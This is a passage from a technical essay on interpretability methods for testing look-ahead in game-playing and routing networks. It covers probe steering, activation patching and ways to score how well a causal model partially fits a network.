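The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added vectors of similar length from probes with random weights. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five sets of vectors, with the standard deviation across the sets.

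| Layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The agent carried out a complete alternative solution, even though the researchers had marked only the first step of the long route. This is much stronger evidence of look-ahead than a fall in the probability of the right move, because a damaged agent would probably wander or push a box into a corner.

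The random controls show why the alternative must be specific. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, they succeeded about 30% of the time on average, but the results varied so much that in each layer at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than half of the levels. With only two routes available, almost any intervention that stops the agent from taking the short one can make it take the long one. The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3 is more convincing, because random vectors rarely produced the long route there. Levels with three routes would be a better test, because steering the agent away from the shortest route wouldn't by itself explain why it took the one the experimenter had marked.

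The success rates also combine two effects. The directional vector is added at the square where the next important step begins, so it may directly trigger that step. The "never" vectors also apply to squares the agent would reach later, so they test look-ahead more directly. In further experiments, Bush and colleagues varied the squares and the strength of the intervention. They also tried to steer the agent to the best solution in levels it normally fails, where success would be especially hard to attribute to damage.

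### Writing to the plan without a probe

A probe may pick up only part of what the network uses. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another agent with the same architecture and found that they could read its plan directly from its internal state. They inspected all 96 of the state's channels, each of which holds one number per square, and found that many correspond to a direction of movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

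Taufeeque and colleagues tested these labels on 10,000 steps of play by changing the channels to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. Changing the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for vectors from a probe for box movements. Changing the agent-movement channels succeeded in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe. They say the figures for agent movements are lower because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the sample included steps when it was.

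The highest scores are the least informative about planning. Intervening on channels that hold the agent's *next* action redirected the agent in 98.9% and 99.7% of cases, but this would happen even if the agent never planned beyond that action. Success in this test also depends only on the immediate action, while Bush and colleagues required the agent to follow a whole route.

A damage test shows which channels the agent needs to carry information from one step to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the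 difference.

The researchers also traced how the agent builds its paths. Certain weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace them. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where long paths are rare. Based on this account, the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The agent could then keep longer paths stable, and it solved a 40 × 40 level. One level is a small sample, but a general disturbance seems unlikely to have made the agent better at a larger puzzle.

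### What a puzzle world makes easier

Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan contains only the agent's own actions. In chess, the player's 3rd move depends on the opponent's reply, which patching has not shown to matter. The researcher can also watch the Sokoban agent carry out its plan and compare the whole route with the predicted one. Leela outputs a single move, and getting the next one requires running it again on a new position.

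The board is also easier to alter, because a wall only blocks a square, whereas an added pawn always has side effects. Bush and colleagues added walls during play to block the route that the probe had decoded. In all five of their examples, the decoded plan changed to another route over the following steps. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

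An experimenter can also give a recurrent agent more time to compute. Bush and colleagues did this in another set of levels, where pushing the nearest box onto a target looks attractive but blocks the only corridor to a second box. They forced the agent to stand still before its first action, which gave it extra rounds of computation. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any extra time. With a corridor of 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to do the same. One would expect this if the agent extended its path backwards from the far end of the corridor to the entrance. Leela always makes one pass through 15 layers, so a chess experimenter can't give it more time in the same way.

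The Sokoban network is also easier to intervene on because it applies the same weights at every square, so one vector for "push right" can work anywhere on the board. A chess move depends on the piece, its starting square and whatever lies between it and its destination, and nobody has found an equally simple vector for it. The Sokoban results show that a network can learn to plan without a built-in model of the game, and they give an example of convincing evidence, but they don't show that Leela plans.

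### Copying a decision from another board

A patch can also redirect a network without giving evidence of look-ahead. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe from a written description of the board. For the best model, they built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece. The same player is to move on both boards, and each board has only one best move, which is different for the two boards.

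In each of 100 pairs of boards, the model ran on one board, the receiver, while its activations at the position where it gives its answer were overwritten with those from the other board, the donor. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model played the donor's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. The unpatched model finds the receiver's best move in only 72 pairs, so 66 is close to the highest figure one could expect. When the activations came from an unrelated board, the model played that board's move in only 12 cases. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged.

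The patch therefore transfers a specific choice, and the random donor rules out general disruption. But by layer 25, the activations at the answer position may already contain the decision. Copying them would change the move even if the model had chosen its move from a lookup table. The chess equivalent would be to copy the activations for all 64 squares just before the policy head.

Tic-tac-toe makes this problem worse because the best move often follows from the current board alone. Suppose X holds the centre and the bottom right corner, and O holds the top left corner and the top middle square. X has to block the top row by playing top right. If O's piece moves from the top middle to the middle left, X has to block the left column by playing bottom left. The boards differ by one piece and have different best moves, but a player can find both moves by spotting two Os in a line.

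Nagar and Tan doubt that their model reasons strategically. A probe for the strategic situation, such as whether a player has a forced win or must block, was only moderately accurate, and training the model to play didn't improve the probe's accuracy. It scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the model learned to rely more on information explicit in the prompt. The patch still works in 66 cases, so its success can't be evidence against that conclusion.

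The null results at earlier layers need equal care because the researchers patched only the answer position. Information about the board may still have been at the words that describe it, and those layers could have done important computation there without changing the result of the patch.

Pairs like these would test look-ahead better if neither player had an immediate win on either board, so that the best moves differed only because of what happens later. The patch should also replace a representation of a later move without changing the representation of the present choice.

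### Steering only the later stops of a route

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) separated the later steps from the present choice in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*. They studied networks that solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points, by building the trip one point at a time. On problems with 100 points, a linear probe on one of these networks, LEHD, identified the point the network would visit two steps ahead in 86% of cases and the point five steps ahead in 22%.

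To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers took its favourite next point, *a*, and its second choice, *b*. They forced the network to choose *b* and recorded the points it then visited. Next they returned to the original decision and added probe vectors to the points that follow *b*, at steps two to five. They left the activations of *a* and *b* themselves alone, and measured how far the gap between the two scores shifted:

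shift = (*z_b* − *z_a*) after steering − (*z_b* − *z_a*) before steering

The shift favoured *b*. Neither adding random vectors of the same length nor steering points that the network would visit much later had much effect. The vectors changed the activations at each point by about a quarter of the activations' original length, a change that wasn't negligible but left the activations pointing in nearly the same direction.

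This is closer to the ideal test than patching h4, because the experimenter strengthens a later part of an alternative plan and predicts which present choice should benefit. But the published measure is a shift in preference, not how many decisions changed. The gap also doesn't show whether *b* gained or *a* lost, which a comparison with a third point would settle.

Askari and colleagues then moved the points that follow *b* so that each lay closer to the one before it, which shortened that route. This intervention needs neither a probe nor a change to the activations. They included only decisions in which *b* had a probability above 20%. LEHD's preference shifted towards *b*. It didn't change meaningfully when they moved the points further apart, moved them in random directions, or moved points much later in the route. A second solver, POMO, which tends to sweep clockwise around the map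 whatever the layout, showed a much smaller shift. One rival explanation remains, which is that LEHD might favour a point with close neighbours even if it didn't plan a route through them.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for the starting point, to which the network has to return, with those for another point it had already visited. If the replacement lay in nearly the same direction, LEHD visited the remaining points in much the same order as before. If it lay in roughly the opposite direction, the new order was more similar to the reverse of the original order (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the original itself (0.39). POMO kept its original order almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.96. General damage would scramble the order rather than reverse it. Because the patch changes where the route has to end, the result shows that LEHD's choices depend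 on its destination, but it is weaker evidence about whether LEHD stores the individual steps in between.

The steering experiment has a natural counterpart in chess. The bilinear probe that Jenner and colleagues trained scores how well a square *y* fits as the 3rd move's target, given the 1st move's target. For line B, that score rises fastest if the activations at 3B move in the direction

*U*ᵀ*V* **h**₁B

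where **h**₁B is the residual stream at 1B, and *U* and *V* are the probe's matrices. A researcher could add this vector at 3B and leave 1A and 1B untouched. If Leela uses what the probe reads, line B's first move should gain on line A's and on unrelated moves as well. Adding the same vector at a square that the same piece could reach, but that plays no part in line B, would serve as a control. Jenner told Filan that it would be nice to make the network choose another move by adding vectors from the probe, but "We don't have any results like that."

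## Scoring a partial match

Almost all of the interventions described so far worked in some positions and failed in others. A middling success rate is hard to interpret. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives the example of a causal model whose predictions hold for 70% of swaps. The model could be mostly right, or it could be completely misleading but happen to agree with the network much of the time.

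### Why scores fall between 0 and 100%

A look-ahead hypothesis about chess can succeed partially for at least three reasons, and each produces its own pattern of failures.

| Reason | Where the patches fail | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leela looks ahead only in some positions | In the same positions, whichever corruption supplies the activations | Patch each position from several corrupted boards |
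| The patched square holds only one precondition of the future move | In any position, when the corruption breaks a different precondition | Group the results by the precondition that each corruption breaks |
| The causal model leaves something out, such as a late preference for safe moves | In positions where the missing factor matters | Look for features that the failures share |

One corruption per puzzle is not enough to distinguish the first two reasons. If a patch on the 3rd move's target square works in 60% of puzzles, Leela may look ahead in 60% of them. Alternatively, the square may always encode only whether a file is open, and 60% of the corruptions may happen to close that file.

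The 70% example comes from a study in which researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, the network kept the numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only their total. In between, several hypotheses about which numbers it had already added were each partly accurate. The researchers concluded that these layers hold different quantities for different inputs, which is the case in the first row of the table.

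### Ten invented puzzles

The choice of measure can hide such patterns. In ten invented puzzles, the right move starts at 80% and its strongest rival at 10%. A researcher patches the third move's target square in two imaginary networks. For simplicity, the patch lowers only the right move's score, so its log-odds fall by the same amount.

| Network | Fall in log-odds in each of the ten puzzles |
|---|---|
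| Concentrated | 4.0, 4.0, 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Spread out | 1.4, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 |

The first network relies heavily on the square in three puzzles and hardly at all in the others. The second relies on it a little in every puzzle. The two networks score as follows on the usual measures.

| Measure | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fall | 1.2 | 1.2 |
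| Median fall | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of falls above 1.0 | 30% | 80% |
| Share of falls above 1.5 | 30% | 0% |
| Share of changed top moves | 30% | 0% |
| Share of changed top moves if the two moves had started at 50% and 40% | 30% | 100% |

The median distinguishes the two networks and the mean can't, but the median would miss any mechanism that operates in fewer than half of the positions. The share of positions above a threshold depends on the threshold chosen, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 reverses which network looks more affected.

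Counting changed top moves seems closest to what we care about because it measures what the network would play. But the count also depends on how much more probable the right move was than the runner-up before the intervention. If the right move had 80% and the runner-up 10%, the right move stays first until its score falls by log(8), or about 2.1. If they had 50% and 40%, a fall of about 0.2 is enough to change the top move.

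The average fall of 1.88 that Jenner and colleagues report for the 3rd move's target square has the same limitation as the invented mean of 1.2. The wide variation between their puzzles suggests that the effect is closer to the concentrated pattern, but the average doesn't show how many puzzles account for it. For the attention links, they published more informative curves that show the size of the effect at each percentile of the puzzles.

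Different measures also give different results on real data. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the links in two attention heads in 3,781 forgotten puzzles, the solution lost first place nearly four times as often as with the control. Its log-odds fell by more than 1 nearly ten times as often (in 18.4% of the puzzles, against 1.9% for the control).

Makelov and colleagues report both kinds of measure for their language-model experiments and prefer the graded one, the average share of the model's preference that a patch removes. A patch that removed 90% of the preference on every input would change none of the answers, so a count of changed answers would score it as a complete failure. Both measures are useful for the look-ahead hypothesis because the graded one shows whether the network uses the information at all, and the count shows how often the network's choice depends on that information.

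### When the right move starts out unlikely

In a forgotten puzzle, the solution may start at 5.8% instead of 80%, which affects each measure differently.

If a patch lowers the solution's score by 1.8 and changes no other score, the solution's log-odds fall by 1.8 from any starting point, but the drop in probability depends on the starting probability. A move that starts at 50% drops to 14%, a loss of 36 percentage points, while a move that starts at 5.8% drops to 1.0%, a loss of about 5. The same patch looks seven times weaker in the second case when its effect is measured in probability.

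Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of metric can also change which parts of a network seem important. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last token of the subject's name stood out much more when they measured probability than when they measured the difference between two answers' scores. They also warn that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer, because an answer already close to 0% has almost no probability left to lose.

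Log-odds avoid much of this problem but not all of it, because the network rarely gives a legal move a probability very close to zero. Suppose that no legal move ever fell below 0.14%, the probability of the worst moves in the running example. A solution starting at 0.6% could then lose at most about 1.5 in log-odds, so it could hardly ever count towards the share of falls above 1.5. The mean and median falls would shrink for the same reason.

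The solution of a forgotten puzzle no longer ranks first in the final output, so looking for a change in the top move there doesn't help. The experimenter has to read the ranking one layer earlier.

The network might give part of the 5.8% to any capture or check. Sandmann and colleagues reason that if the remaining probability comes from look-ahead, interventions on look-ahead should reduce it. A clear fall would therefore suggest that look-ahead contributes, but a small fall could mean either that it contributes little or that the late layers have already removed most of its contribution.

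### How the 2026 study defines presence

An alternative to a fixed threshold is to compare squares with each other, since a low starting probability limits the effect of patching any of them. Sandmann and colleagues require the effect of patching the 3rd move's target to exceed the 95th percentile for random squares, and 85.9% of their forgotten puzzles passed this test.

The chance level follows from the definition. If the 3rd move's target were no different from a random square, about 5% of puzzles would pass. Let *π* be the share of puzzles in which the square really is special, and suppose that all of these pass, along with a share *r* of the rest. Then

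0.859 = *π* + *r*(1 − *π*), so *π* = (0.859 − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 5%, *π* is about 85%, so chance hardly affects the result. But squares that matter for the current tactics might pass much more often than random ones, even if neither player will move to them. If such squares passed half the time, *π* would be 72%. Nobody has measured their pass rate, so the share of puzzles in which the square matters *because of a future move* could be well below 85.9%.

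The test can also miss look-ahead if the corruption is unsuitable or the network holds a second copy of the information. The 85.9% could therefore overstate or understate how often Leela looks ahead in these puzzles.

It also leaves out the 35% of forgotten puzzles that had no usable corruption or had overlapping squares. The puzzles that passed make up 56% of all forgotten puzzles. If every untested puzzle had passed, the figure would be 91%.

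A network can pass with a small effect. If 95% of patches on random squares lowered the log-odds by less than 0.05, the spread-out network in the invented example would pass in all ten puzzles. The concentrated one would pass in six, including three where the log-odds fell by only 0.1. The definition is also ambiguous about whether the 95th percentile comes from the other squares in the same puzzle or from random squares pooled across all puzzles. With a pooled cut-off, a network would pass more easily in a puzzle where it is sensitive to every patch.

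The percentage is good evidence that the 3rd move's target stands out in most of the tested puzzles. It is not an estimate of how often look-ahead decides the move, because the network plays a different move in all of these puzzles.

### Measuring the distance between two models

A more general approach to partial fit is to measure how wrong the causal model's predictions are. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the fact that there are two ways to find out what an intervention does. In chess terms, the experimenter can patch the network and translate the result into the causal model's vocabulary, or make the matching change in the causal model and read off its prediction:

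error = distance(translated result of the patch, prediction of the causal model)

In the strictest version, the causal model is an approximation to within *α* if the error never exceeds *α* for any allowed intervention in any situation. An *α* of zero means an exact match. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance used to measure error, since people care about different mistakes. They also loosen the definition in two ways. One averages the error over situations, weighted by how likely each is, and the other uses the probability that the error is at least *β*. Both still take the worst result over all allowed interventions.

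The invented puzzles show how much this choice matters. Suppose the look-ahead hypothesis predicts a fall of 4 in every puzzle, the same fall that copying the entire corrupted board would cause. The error for each puzzle is the difference between 4 and the actual fall.

| Error | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Share of at least 0.5 | 70% | 100% |
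| Share of at least 3.5 | 70% | 0% |

The hypothesis describes the spread-out network better when scored by its largest error, even though none of its predictions there are close. It describes the concentrated network better when scored with *β* = 0.5, because three of its predictions there are nearly right. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different purposes. The three accurate predictions matter to a researcher who wants to know whether Leela *ever* looks ahead, while the seven large errors matter to someone who wants to predict its play in general.

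As with chess corruptions, one change in the abstract model usually corresponds to many possible changes in the detailed system. For example, a room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but nobody would set the temperature that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out an abstract intervention, and average the error over these ways as well.

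In the running example, an experimenter can carry out the abstract intervention "the rook no longer mates" with a black pawn on h6, a white pawn on g4 or some other change. The usual procedure selects the change that affects the weak model's output least and gives it all the weight. The resulting score describes that kind of change, and it might be quite different if each way of preventing the mate had equal weight.

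### Look-ahead in some positions, heuristics in others

If Leela looks ahead only in some positions, a single causal model for all of them will fail. In an early solution, Geiger and colleagues looked for the largest set of inputs on which the causal model never fails. They took 1,000 examples, connected two if swaps between them succeeded in both directions, and searched for the largest group in which every pair was connected. This method is very strict, since one failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same group.

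*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* relaxes the requirement and uses several causal models, each for the inputs it fits. For chess, a combined model could be:

positions in group 1: position → *L* → 1st move
positions in group 2: position → 1st move

*L* stands for whether the later moves make the first one good. The researchers call the second line the trivial model. It specifies nothing about what happens inside the network, so no patch can refute it. They define a combined model's *strength* as the share of inputs outside the trivial model, and its *faithfulness* as its interchange intervention accuracy on the inputs it explains. Moving difficult positions to group 2 raises faithfulness but lowers strength, and if every position were in group 2, the model would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

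The second half of "look-ahead in some positions, heuristics in others" is therefore the trivial model if "heuristics" just means "whatever else the network does". To make it a real hypothesis, the experimenter has to name a heuristic, the site that holds it and the patches that should change the move. For instance, the network might store at h4 only whether a rook can reach that square. Patching h4 from the board with a pawn on g4 should then stop the sacrifice, and patching it from the board with a pawn on h6 should not.

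To assign inputs to models, the researchers ran the swaps and ranked the inputs by how often their swaps succeeded. They then added inputs to a group one by one, in that order, for as long as the group's accuracy stayed above a chosen level. They repeated this with the next model on the remaining inputs. On one task, GPT-2 Small evaluated 64 short logical formulas, such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)". In one comparison that required perfect accuracy, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while combinations of two covered 75%.

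### Choosing the positions after seeing the results

Using the same swaps to assign inputs to a group and to measure how well the model fits that group can make the fit look better than it is. Suppose a patch unrelated to look-ahead changes the network's move in 20% of 1,000 positions, more or less at random. An experimenter who assigns those 200 positions to look-ahead and the others to heuristics gets a combined model with a strength of 20% and a perfect score. With new corruptions for the same 200 positions, the success rate would fall to about 20%. In the invented set of ten puzzles, keeping only the three strongest raises the mean fall from 1.2 to 3.9.

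Selection can produce a perfect score even without randomness. In the logic task, suppose the hypothesis is that a site holds *X*′, the value of the formula's first half, but the network ignores that site. In 32 of the 64 formulas, *X*′ can't affect the answer, because the rest of the formula determines it (as in "*X*′ and false"). For swaps among these formulas, the causal model predicts that the answer won't change, and it doesn't, because the network ignores the site. The useless site therefore covers 50% of the inputs with perfect accuracy.

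A second useless site can then cover half of the remaining 32 formulas. If its variable is whether a "not" stands before *X*, swaps within a group of formulas that share the same value of that variable should again change nothing. Together, the two useless sites cover 75%, exactly the coverage reported above, so that result is no evidence that the network stores these variables. Another combination covered 88%, more than two useless sites would.

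The chess equivalent would be a group of positions in which the corruption leaves the best move unchanged. The existing procedure discards such corruptions. Anyone who adds them as controls should score them separately, or they will raise the accuracy of squares that have no effect.

Defining the groups by something other than the patches that supply the score fixes the selection problem. Li and colleagues also sort inputs by whether swaps between them succeed, but then train a classifier to predict the group of *new* inputs from their features. In their logic task, the classifier succeeded both when the features were the truth values of the formula's parts and when they came from inside the network. Swaps also worked well within each of two groups but badly between them, which suggested that the causal model was missing a variable. When they added it and repeated the procedure, they found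 another missing variable.

For chess, the features could be the pattern of target squares, whether the solution is a sacrifice, or how much probability the weak model gives the solution. If a rule based on these features identified the positions where patching the 3rd move's target works, including positions not used to find the rule, the claim that the network looks ahead in some positions would become a testable claim about which positions those are.

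### What to report

A score needs a chance level that fits the test. For a patch on the 3rd move's target square, the most useful comparison is the pass rate for patches on a tactically similar square outside the principal variation. For interchange intervention accuracy, it is the score at a site the network doesn't use, measured on the same pairs after the same selection.

The whole distribution is worth showing as well as the mean, and Jenner and colleagues describe a simple way to add error bars. The number of puzzles below a given percentile follows a binomial distribution. With 22,500 puzzles sorted by effect, the true 90th percentile should lie between the effects of about the 20,162nd and 20,338th puzzles. They add that unknown systematic errors might be much larger than these statistical errors. The choice of corruptions is an obvious possible source of systematic error.

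A study should count failures separately, split into positions without a usable corruption, positions excluded because squares overlapped, and positions where the patch had no effect. A few examples of the last kind would let readers judge the explanations for them.

If any choice is made by looking at results, the final score must come from fresh positions. When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from safe moves, they chose the strength of the intervention on a random half of the puzzles and measured the share solved on the other half. They repeated this for 200 random splits.

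Finally, each position should have several corruptions that break different preconditions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a network and a wide range of changes for confirming a hypothesis, because patching results hold only for the kinds of input tested. Extra corruptions are not as informative as extra positions, however. If the results of *k* corruptions of the same position have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* positions are worth

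*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent patches. With 1,000 positions, three corruptions each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 patches count as 1,500. The correlation is itself worth reporting. If it is high, the effect depends mainly on the position, as one would expect if Leela looks ahead in some positions and not in others. If it is low, the effect depends mainly on what the corruption changed, and the square may hold only part of the future move.
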